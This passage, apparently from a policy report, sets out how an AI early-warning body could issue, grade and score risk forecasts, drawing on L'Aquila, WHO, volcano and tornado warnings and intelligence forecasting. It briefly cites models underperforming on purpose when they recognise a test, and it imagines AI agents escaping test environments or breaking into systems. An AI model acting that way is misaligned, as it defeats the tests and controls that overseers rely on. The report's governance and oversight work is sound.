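Developers can also avoid a trigger by staying just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation and would base most controls on measures averaged over recent weeks or months, which are harder to game than a sharp limit. Controls would still tighten at once if a model crossed a preset danger line. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes underperform on purpose when they recognise a test, so a trigger based on test scores might never go off.

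The most famous example used to argue for judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983. In *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, Cuthbertson describes how Petrov's screen showed five incoming American missiles. Protocol required him to alert his superiors, but he didn't trust the recently installed computer system, which had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. On 27 June 2026, however, OpenAI's on-call staff wrongly judged that an alert could be set aside.

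Acting on a false alarm might have started a nuclear war in Petrov's case, whereas in OpenAI's it meant delaying a test. Minor, easily reversed steps, such as halting a test for a day, can therefore follow automatically from a trigger. Steps that would do more harm if the alarm were false need somebody's judgement first. Mehta's model for these is "guided discretion", in which an official must respond publicly to a published indicator but may decide against acting. An AI body could be required to decide within a day of a trigger, and to give written reasons if it decides not to act.

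### A single declaration or graded levels

For many years, the World Health Organization (WHO) had only one level of international health emergency for its director-general to declare. When its expert committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, the members were divided, and the director-general did not declare an emergency. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. Governments have since added a second level, the "pandemic emergency", but it is above the original level, so it doesn't help when experts think it is too early to declare even the original one.

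A single declaration is easy to notice and understand, and governments can attach money and legal powers to it.

Volcano agencies use graded alert levels. The US Geological Survey has four for people on the ground (normal, advisory, watch and warning) and a separate colour code for aircraft, because lava can threaten a village when flying is safe, and ash can endanger aircraft even when people on the ground are not at risk. An AI body might need one scale for organisations that AI agents could break into and another for developers running similar tests.

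Alert levels fail if people don't know how to respond to them. On 18 November 2019, New Zealand raised the alert level for the volcano Whakaari from 1 to 2, on a scale that goes up to 5. The level described the degree of volcanic unrest, not the chance of an eruption. Boat tours continued, and 47 people were on the island when Whakaari erupted on 9 December, 22 of whom died.

The Met Office, the UK's weather service, attaches advice to each of its warning levels. Green means no severe weather, yellow "be aware", amber "be prepared" and red "take action". Forecasters choose the colour from a grid that combines likelihood and impact, so an unlikely but very damaging storm can get a more serious warning than a likely but minor one. Economou and colleagues object that the Met Office never states the losses behind the grid, so nobody can check whether it assigns the right colours. They specified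 losses for a householder and for a forecaster, applied them to two winters of rain forecasts for Devon, and got warnings that differed from the Met Office's.

Official warnings about AI have so far included neither alert levels nor numerical probabilities. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) reported that the agencies urged organisations to patch software, replace old systems and limit access to critical ones. That advice is sound at almost any probability of attack, which is probably why the agencies did not need to state one. With only a warning like this, the banks in the example would still not know whether to disconnect on Friday.

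In November, AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) quotes the now-published letter, in which the institute called itself "highly uncertain". That is candid, but one reader could take it to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance.

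An AI body could publish a warning level and the probability together. The level might change at 1%, 5% and 20%, and each level could come with a short list of precautions that are usually worth taking. Most recipients would follow the list, while those with unusual costs could use the probability to decide which precautions to take.

### L'Aquila, 2009

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Some schools evacuated. A local laboratory technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, issued earthquake predictions based on measurements of radon gas, and the press spread them. At least two were false alarms, but people were frightened.

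On 31 March the national Department of Civil Protection brought its major-risks commission of experts to the city. *Lessons of L’Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) describes an earlier phone call, tapped by investigators, in which the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that "we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting was "more of a media operation". He added that the experts would say a hundred small tremors were better than silence, because they released energy.

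Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, wrongly told the press that scientists saw no danger because the ground was steadily discharging energy. The experts then met briefly and correctly concluded that there was no reason to treat a series of small earthquakes as a sure sign of a large one, but their conclusion left out that the chance of a large one had gone up. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists did raise the possibility of a major earthquake during the meeting, but the public heard De Bernardinis's reassurance instead.

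Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a stronger tremor shook the city. Many people in the region spend the night outdoors after a tremor like that. Vincenzo Vittorini's wife and nine-year-old daughter were terrified, but he remembered the official reassurances and persuaded them to stay in their flat. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed the building, and his wife and daughter were among the 309 people killed.

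In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. The judge, Marco Billi, faulted the scientists' analysis of the risk and wrote that he had not convicted anyone for failing to predict an earthquake. Physics World reported that he also criticised them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in the media operation.

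An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). It acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's supreme court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015 and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015). INGV, the national geophysics institute, also published the confirmation of the acquittals. A court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

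The cost-loss rule shows what was wrong with the reassurance. Jordan estimates that the tremors may have raised the chance of a large earthquake as much as 100-fold, but that a false alarm was still more than 100 times as likely as a miss. The chance was therefore below 1%, and evacuating a city would have been hard to justify. A night in the car was easier to justify. Even at a chance of one in a thousand, a precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than a thousandth of the loss, and Vittorini stood to lose his family. Officials gave the whole city one answer, and families with very low thresholds for taking precautions relied on it. Jordan calls this kind of reassurance an "anti-alarm" because people took it as a promise that no large earthquake would come.

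After the disaster, Italy convened an international commission of ten scientists, chaired by Jordan. It mainly advised separating the people who estimate a hazard from those who choose the response. Scientists should give probabilities, and civil authorities should weigh the burden of protective measures against the consequences of being wrong. The authorities should set thresholds before a crisis and publish probabilities in quiet times as well, so that people get used to them.

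*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), by the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, is less convincing when it recommends an independent panel of experts that reports directly to the head of Civil Protection. At the time that was Bertolaso, who had appointed the commission and had wanted a media operation. A panel's independence does the public little good if only the head of the department sees its estimates. The commission's advice to inform the public continuously would help more, because an official can't easily announce that there is no danger on a day when the published chance of an earthquake has risen a hundredfold.

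### Who estimates and who decides in AI

An AI developer often owns the evidence of a danger and can also remove that danger, so the probability of an incident depends on what the developer decides to do. Earthquake forecasting is different because seismologists run their own instruments and nobody can prevent an earthquake.

Forecasters can partly address this by giving a probability for each option. For example, a break-in that would cost $1 billion might have a 12% chance of happening if a developer continues its tests unchanged.

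| Option | Chance of a break-in | Cost of the option | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the tests | 3% | $20 million | $90 million | $70 million |
| Block internet access | 5% | $5 million | $70 million | $65 million |

Pausing is slightly better. But if the developer's engineers persuaded the forecasters that the chance with blocked access was 4%, one percentage point lower, blocking would be worth $75 million and become the better option. Only the developer's data can support that change, and the developer would much rather not pause, so the people with the best evidence about the remedy also have a stake in the recommendation.

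Separation is still useful, but it has to cover the evidence as well as the decision. The forecasters should see the logs behind any claim about a fix, and should ask for a staged escape attempt if there are no logs. If the developer refuses both, the forecasters can assume that the fix does nothing. Mehta would also give outsiders' tests less weight when the testers had limited access. In his illustrative weights, an hour of testing through the public interface counts one-fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model. His expert groups would include developers' technical staff in rotation, but those staff would have to stand aside when a report concerned their employer.

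Separating forecasters and officials completely would be a mistake, because forecasters need to know which options are realistic and officials need someone to explain the basis for a 5% estimate. *The Co-Production of Scientific Advice and Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Scolobig, Mechler and colleagues, 2014) looks at L'Aquila with a view to this kind of joint work. The two groups can discuss the options together, as long as the forecasters then write down their numbers without the officials in the room.

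Someone also has to be responsible for deciding whether to issue a warning. In October 2026 the British government was still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

### A decision procedure

The procedure below is one way to divide the work inside an early-warning body. The time limits are judgements, and a body should change them if drills show that they don't work.

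| Situation | Who may issue the warning | Time limit | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack is under way | the duty officer, alone | 1 hour | the organisations under attack and, if known, the developer |
| A trigger goes off or a forecast passes a threshold | the head of warnings, after hearing the forecasters | 24 hours | the organisations most at risk |
| The danger grows over several weeks | the head of warnings, after telling the director | 7 days | the public |

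If the head of warnings hasn't decided within 24 hours, the warning still goes to the organisations most at risk. This will cause some false alarms, but the delays of 2026 suggest that indecision is the more likely failure. Any two forecasters should be able to start the 24-hour clock themselves, in case a new kind of danger doesn't set off any of the triggers.

The body should record *dissent* before anyone knows who was right. The warning includes the range of the forecasters' separate estimates. Anyone who disagrees with the decision explains why in a paragraph written the same day, and the head of warnings must answer it. WHO did something similar with mpox in July 2022. Nine members of its committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The director-general declared one anyway, and WHO published the arguments on both sides.

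Only the director should be able to veto a warning, and only in writing, with reasons that the body publishes within 90 days. Except during an attack, the developer gets two hours to correct factual errors, but it can't stop or delay the warning, because its own threshold for warning may be ten times too high. A security agency may remove technical details that would help an attacker. Ministers can disagree publicly, but they shouldn't be able to hold back the forecast or describe it as more reassuring than it is.

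Each warning also needs an expiry date, or people will lose track of which ones still apply. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless it renews them. AI moves faster, so 14 days is a reasonable limit for a warning about a particular group of agents. When the warning expires, the body should send out the new probability and not declare the danger over, which would be another anti-alarm. If the chance of an attack has fallen from 12% to 3%, the software-sharing site can accept uploads again, but the banks should stay offline.

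## How calibration is measured and maintained

Staying offline at a forecast of 3% makes sense for the banks only if an incident follows about three in a hundred such forecasts. If the real figure is one in a hundred, the risk is below their 2% threshold and they should reconnect. The body therefore has to keep comparing its forecasts with what happened, which is very hard for rare AI incidents, though fairly easy in weather forecasting for rain.

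### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts, so zero is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

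Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% but says 5% to avoid alarming people can expect a worse score, 0.0925 instead of 0.09.

Suppose a body made 100 forecasts of small events, such as whether a particular developer would report a blocked escape attempt that month.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events | Share that happened |
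|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The Brier score for this record is 0.109. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so scorers divide it into three parts: Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | base rate × (1 − base rate) | 0.1600 |
| Resolution | average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate | 0.0525 |
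| Reliability | average squared gap between each group's forecast and its share | 0.0015 |

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so forecasters can't change it. Resolution is high when they can tell dangerous months from quiet ones. Reliability measures the gap between forecasts and outcomes, so a lower value means better calibration. Here the whole gap comes from events forecast at 10%, which happened only 5% of the time.

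Suppose a rival forecaster had answered "20%" to all 100 questions. Her reliability score would be zero, the best possible, so she would be better calibrated than the body. Her resolution would also be zero, and her Brier score would be 0.16. Her forecasts would be useless for warning because they wouldn't show which months were dangerous. A recipient who acts above 10% would take precautions all year, and one who acts above 40% never would.

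Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. The body could restate its 10% forecasts as 5%, but no adjustment would make the rival's forecasts informative.

### Too few events to judge by

Weather forecasters faced the problem of rare events in the 1880s. John Park Finley of the US Army's weather service made 2,803 tornado forecasts, and about 97% of them were right. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that somebody who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98% of the time. That person would have missed all 51 tornadoes, though, while Finley forecast 28 of them.

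The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gives rare events the right probability from one who rules them out. If events happen 5% of the time, someone who always says 5% scores 0.0475 and someone who always says 0% scores 0.05, where lower is better. A logarithmic score separates them better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who gave 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. An early-warning body should probably publish both scores.

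A better scoring formula does not make up for having few events to score. Suppose the forecasters make 40 independent forecasts of 5% in a year, and each event does have a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so a year without incidents is weak evidence that the forecasters are alarmist.

It is just as hard to notice when forecasts are too low. Suppose the body gives each of 40 events a 5% chance, but the true chance is 10%. A standard test would reject the forecasts if five or more of the events happened, because that would occur less than 5% of the time if the forecasts were right. The test would catch the error only 37% of the time. The next table shows roughly how many forecasts the body needs to catch such an error 80% of the time, using the usual approximation for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

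| Stated probability | Real rate | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 30 |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |

At 40 forecasts a year, it takes nearly four years to collect 150 forecasts and 20 years to collect 800. The bottom row covers the range in which the banks have to decide.

These figures depend on the forecasts being independent, and in AI they are not. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as unrelated. One new release could also raise the chance of a break-in at ten kinds of organisation at once.

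In an extreme case, the 40 forecasts would form four groups of ten, and the events in each group would either all happen or all fail to happen. The chance of a year without incidents would then be 0.95^4, or 81%, even if 5% was the correct probability for every event. With a milder correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard correction divides the number of forecasts by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 40 forecasts then contain about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the body needs about 550 forecasts instead of 150.

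### How weather services check warnings

The US National Weather Service checks each tornado warning against reports from the ground. A forecaster draws an area on a map and sets an expiry time. If someone confirms a tornado inside the area before the warning expires, the warning counts as a hit; otherwise it is a false alarm. The service then calculates the share of tornadoes it warned of, the average lead time, and the false-alarm ratio. Roughly seven in ten tornado warnings are false alarms.

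In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), Harold Brooks and James Correia examined warnings from 1986 to 2016. In 2012 the false-alarm ratio fell, but so did the lead time and the share of tornadoes that the service caught. They linked the change to shorter warnings and an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Anyone who looked only at the false-alarm ratio would have mistaken the forecasters' greater reluctance to warn for greater skill.

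Tornado reports are also incomplete. If a tornado crosses empty farmland and nobody sees it, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. The local office that issued the warning also usually gathers the reports that confirm it. Both problems would be worse for an AI body, because a developer can hide an incident more easily than anyone can hide tornado damage.

Calibration can be measured for forecasts of the daily chance of rain, but not for tornado warnings, which give a yes or no rather than a probability. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) names meteorologists and bridge players as experts who are very well calibrated. Both groups make many forecasts and quickly find out whether they were right.

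### Earthquake forecasts lodged in advance

Earthquake forecasters used to test their models on whichever regions, periods and magnitude scales they preferred, which made the results hard to compare. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) began in California in 2007 to solve this problem. By 2018 it had testing centres on four continents and was testing more than 400 models and model versions, according to *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018).

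Before a CSEP test starts, the participants agree on the region, the grid of cells, the magnitudes, the length of the test, the earthquake catalogue that the forecasts will be judged against, and the scores. Each team then submits its forecast, usually the number of earthquakes it expects in each cell, and can't change the forecast or reinterpret the data afterwards. If a forecast varies from day to day, the team submits its source code and the centre runs it automatically. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes CSEP as an independent entity that supplies the data, keeps the inventory of models and publishes the standards, so no team evaluates its own model.

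Sixteen earthquake forecasting models for California show why it matters to lodge forecasts in advance. Their builders had combined the best existing forecast with others, and five of the combinations did significantly better than the original when tested on earthquakes from 2006 to 2010. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) then scored all 16 on the next ten years, which brought 40 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more. None of them significantly beat the original forecast. The builders had guarded against overfitting by using a score that penalised extra complexity, but they had only 31 past earthquakes to fit the models to. An AI body that tunes a method on the incidents of 2026 should expect a similar loss of accuracy on later incidents.

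CSEP also tests forecasts for the following day. In the preprint *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues scored more than 50,000 of these forecasts, from 27 models, against 597 earthquakes. About 95% of the models were consistent with the sizes of the earthquakes and two-thirds with their locations, but only a quarter with their number. Bayona's earlier paper, *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, found that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods. An AI body could likewise know which organisations are most exposed and still overestimate the probability of an incident at every one of them.

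CSEP launched its Italian earthquake forecasting experiment on 1 August 2009. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports that researchers submitted 18 forecasts to a testing centre in Zurich. It also discusses the trade-off between getting a robust result and keeping the test short. Schorlemmer and colleagues explain that nobody can strictly confirm a long-term model until its whole forecast period has passed, which is impractical for a 50-year forecast. A model can fail much sooner if an earthquake happens that it had ruled out.

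An AI testing centre could copy nearly all these rules, but it would have no equivalent of the earthquake catalogue unless developers shared their incident records.

### Scoring Canadian intelligence

Intelligence analysts work under conditions closer to those of AI incident warning, with vaguely defined events and secret evidence. Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) found that many people in American intelligence resist such measurement and prefer to have colleagues critique the analysis.

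Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit, was an exception because he had his analysts record a number behind each verbal forecast, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". David Mandel, a defence scientist who worked with him on the study, explained in Policy Options that readers of the reports never saw the numbers, but seeing them reminded the analysts what their words were supposed to mean.

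Mandel and Barnes collected the judgements that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Many of them were impossible to score.

| Stage | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

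Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened. They coded separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both coded, and they agreed on 90% of those.

The Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.016 for reliability), so the analysts' forecasts accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes. Mandel and Barnes then checked whether leaving out hard-to-score cases had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they included the unclear outcomes as partial hits and misses, the score rose only to 0.090. Treating words such as "could" as 50% forecasts raised it to 0.097.

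The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a follow-up with 2,013 scorable forecasts, again found good calibration and underconfidence.

These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about rare events. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that the forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. The analysts also couldn't choose a probability between 0% and 10%, so the study can't show whether they could tell 1% from 5%. Barnes also ran the division whose forecasts he was studying, which is a potential conflict of interest even though outsiders coded the outcomes.

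Mandel and Barnes also showed how a unit might correct its forecasts before sending them out. They replaced 75% with 90%, 90% with 100%, 25% with 10% and 10% with 0%. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction, and warn that a correction based on a small set of forecasts may not be reliable.

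A warning body should also be cautious because replacing 10% with 0%, though it improved the average, would remove forecasts on which the banks would have acted. The body should correct only the parts of the scale where it has plenty of outcomes, and should never round a small risk down to zero.

### More evidence about rare incidents

AI risk modellers have no disasters to check their models against, and the models exist partly to prevent disasters. But the body can still collect indirect evidence.

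Scoring smaller events and near misses is the quickest way to get a longer record. Between January 2013 and July 2016, the Californian experiment recorded only seven earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and the models' scores swung widely at first. Lowering the threshold to 3.95 raised the count to 131. The AI equivalent is to forecast blocked escape attempts and unauthorised messages as well as break-ins.

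Using minor events to check forecasts of serious ones works better for earthquakes, because seismologists have a well-tested rule, the Gutenberg–Richter law, for how the number of small earthquakes relates to the number of large ones. Nobody has such a rule for AI incidents, so forecasters could be perfectly calibrated on blocked break-in attempts and still be wrong about the number of successful ones by a factor of five.

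The body can also divide a long-range forecast into shorter steps. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that an agent tries to leave its test environment this month, a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds if it does, and a 50% chance that the agent enters somebody else's system if that succeeds. Multiplied together, these give a 2% chance that all three happen. The body can score the first forecast within weeks and compare the second with the results of staged attempts. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of risk models in this way, for example by comparing an estimate of how much a model helps novice hackers with the results of a randomised trial. But the last step may go unscored for years, and checking the steps will not reveal a route to harm that the forecasters left out.

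Pooling several years of forecasts helps if the forecasters' errors stay much the same, which is doubtful when the agents keep changing. Suppose none of the first 75 forecasts of 5% comes true, and eight of the next 75 do. The pooled rate is 5.3%, which looks like excellent calibration, even though the forecasts were probably too high at first and too low later.

Comparing the body with rival forecasters on the same questions reduces the effect of luck, because an unusual year affects them all. But when no events occur, whoever gave the lowest forecasts always gets the best score. Over 40 questions with no events, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0001 and one who always says 5% scores 0.0025, even if 5% was the better estimate of the risk. The body should therefore decide in advance how many events must occur before it names a winner. Rivals can also share a mistake, as the experts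 and superforecasters did when both underestimated AI progress.

Seeded exercises produce results within a day. Staff might prepare 60 case files from simulated networks, 15 of which end in a break-in, and show forecasters only the early signals. A forecaster who gives those 15 much higher probabilities than the rest can evidently recognise danger. The exercise is therefore a good test of resolution, but it measures calibration badly because staff chose to have a quarter of the cases end in a break-in, and the real share may be far lower.

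Forecasters could do well on all these tests and still be wrong to give a serious incident a 5% chance. Poor results would be more informative, because forecasters who can't predict next month's blocked attempts are unlikely to do better with next year's break-ins.

### When a warning works

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose the body warns a software-sharing site, the site stops uploads for a day, and nothing happens. Perhaps no agent was going to attack, or one found the uploads closed and gave up.

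Suppose the body issues 100 warnings, each giving a 30% chance of an attack if nobody acts. The recipients all act, and their precautions prevent two-thirds of the attacks. About 10 attacks happen instead of 30, so the false-alarm ratio is 90% instead of 70%, and the forecasts look three times too high. If the forecasters then lower their forecasts to 10%, the software-sharing site, which acts only above 10%, will stop taking precautions and the attacks will return.

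A warning can prompt action that prevents the incident, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was accurate. Seismologists don't have this problem because nobody can prevent an earthquake. Intelligence analysts largely avoid it because they do not act on their own forecasts, as Mandel and Barnes note, though the governments they advise may. A warning body's position is more like a doctor's. If the patient recovers, few people ask whether the original prognosis was too gloomy.

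Conditional forecasts help in part. The body can forecast a 30% chance of an attack if the site leaves uploads open and a 10% chance if it closes them. Only one of these forecasts can be checked against an outcome, which makes scoring harder, and the Canadian study left out its conditional forecasts. An AI body could score the 10% forecasts at sites that close uploads and the 30% forecasts at sites that don't. But a site that ignores a warning may have unusually good defences or unusually careless managers, so what happens there is a poor guide to what would have happened at other sites if they had ignored it too.

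The body can make a fairer comparison when it has to warn many organisations. If it has 200 to phone and can reach only 20 an hour, it can call them in random order. The organisations still waiting then show roughly what happens without a warning, and the random order does not make the calls take longer.

Reviewers can also look at individual cases afterwards. They might find blocked logins at the site, or a developer's log of an agent's failed attempt to upload something. Suppose attacks followed 6 of the body's 40 warnings. For the other 34, reviewers find that precautions stopped an attack in 9 cases and that no attack was coming in 15, and they can't tell in 10.

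| How to count the 34 | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All as false alarms | 34 | 85% |
| The 9 stopped attacks as successes | 25 | 63% |
| The 10 unclear cases as successes too | 15 | 38% |

The body should publish all three figures, though it will be tempted to quote only the 38%. The reviewers should come from outside the body, define a stopped attack in writing before they open the files, and not see the original probabilities. Even then, they depend on logs that belong to the developer or the site, and an agent deterred by an access restriction may have left no trace.

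### Rules for keeping score

The body needs a *locked record*. Before each forecast period starts, the body should write down the question, the probability, and the source and date that will settle the question, and give a copy to an outside organisation. If a forecast is secret, the body can publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The record should include forecasts the body never published and warnings the director vetoed. If forecasters revise a probability every week, the body should decide in advance which version counts, or somebody will be tempted to pick the last and most accurate one.

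Forecasts can be lost for reasons other than power failures. CSEP permanently lost some of its Californian forecasts through processing failures, and it retired one model over a software licence. Its public archive, *A Benchmark Database of Ten Years of Prospective Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts* (2025), covers 25 models, two fewer than the later analysis. An AI body should also keep a list of missing forecasts, because they might have been the worst ones.

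*Outside scoring* means that people who do not work for the body decide what happened. Two of them should code the same sample separately, as in the Canadian study. The body should also publish the share of questions the scorers couldn't settle, which was about 20% of the numerical forecasts in that study. If that share rises, the questions have probably become vaguer.

Each forecaster should get feedback, as should the director. A monthly table can show calibration and resolution separately, because a forecaster whose forecasts are always slightly too high needs a correction, while one who can't tell dangerous months from quiet ones needs better information or training. One missed attack should not make everybody raise their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes cite the worry that intelligence agencies swing between tolerating false alarms and tolerating misses, depending on which error was criticised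 most recently. The body can reduce this by discussing individual misses immediately but changing its method only at a formal review.

The body should then publish any revision of its method with a version number, a date and the reasons. For a while, it should use both the old and new methods on the same questions, so that people can compare them on events that neither method's designers had seen. It should keep the old method's scores in the record. Testing the new method on past incidents is fine as a rough check, but it isn't enough on its own, since all 16 Californian models went through that stage.

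Finally, the body needs *re-testing* when circumstances change. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants favoured updating risk models when the evidence changes, and not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a central assumption could each be a reason. To notice a failed assumption, the body must have recorded the assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the forecasters were.

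Changes in reporting rules distort calibration as well as incident counts. If a new law doubled the share of incidents that become public, events that forecasters had correctly given a 10% chance would appear to happen nearly 20% of the time. The scorers should start a new row in the calibration table on the day the law takes effect.

However, every new row starts with no outcomes, so a body that starts one after each major model release may never reach 150 forecasts in any row. It should publish the results since the last change next to the pooled results, with the range of true event rates consistent with each. If one of 30 forecasts of 5% is followed by an event, that range is about 0.1% to 17%.

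## What builds and damages public trust in warnings

Even a well-calibrated forecast is useless to people who ignore it. The usual explanation is that they don't trust the forecaster, and "trust" can mean several things. It can mean believing that a body is competent and usually judges risks well, or that it is honest and reports what it really thinks. It can also mean being willing to act on the body's warnings, which depends both on what people believe and on what they would have to give up to do so.

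When people decide whether to act on a warning, they may weigh the expense or effort involved as well as their trust in the body that issued it. A manager at a software-sharing site may consider the body competent and honest but still leave uploads open, because closing them for a day would cost $3 million. Someone who thinks the body is alarmist may still change a password, because it takes two minutes. Most studies measure only some of these beliefs and actions, so studies that measured different things can seem to contradict each other.

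### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The most worrying evidence comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The study measured only deaths and injuries, so the explanation that people had stopped responding to warnings is an inference, and the study did not measure what people thought of the forecasters.

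Lead time mattered about as much as false alarms. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties simply by warning of more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. Simmons still saw merit in cutting false alarms in an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017).

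Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed residents within a month of a severe storm and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). Each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds that a resident had taken any protective action. Trust in local weather forecasters made no clear difference to whether people acted.

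A later study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to county records. Neither the local false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow future warnings, and 38% said it would make them second-guess those warnings. People felt relieved and grateful after false alarms, and no angrier than they had felt after the warnings.

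An experiment can vary the false-alarm rate while holding everything else constant. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised the students, recommending salt too readily to some and too rarely to others. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results for 354 students over 60 nights.

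| Computer advised salt above | False alarms | Freezes missed, of 18 | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

An influence of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference, because students decided much as a comparison group without any advice did. At the 40% threshold, students reported the most trust and took the least notice. A body that relied on a satisfaction survey would have picked that threshold, although the advice missed 11 of the 18 freezes. (The trust question probably measured belief in competence more than in honesty, since a computer program has no obvious motive to lie about frost.)

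Half of the groups that received advice also saw the probability of frost. At the 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised the influence of the advice from 1.11 to 1.20. Raising the threshold to 30%, which reduced false alarms, made no significant difference. Seeing the probability may also have raised trust, but that result was weak and could be due to chance.

Showing people a probability can make them less likely to act when it is low, as it usually will be for AI. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above about 17%. Between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They may have taken a one-in-five chance to mean that frost wouldn't come. The banks in the earlier example should disconnect at 2%, which is even easier to mistake for "no".

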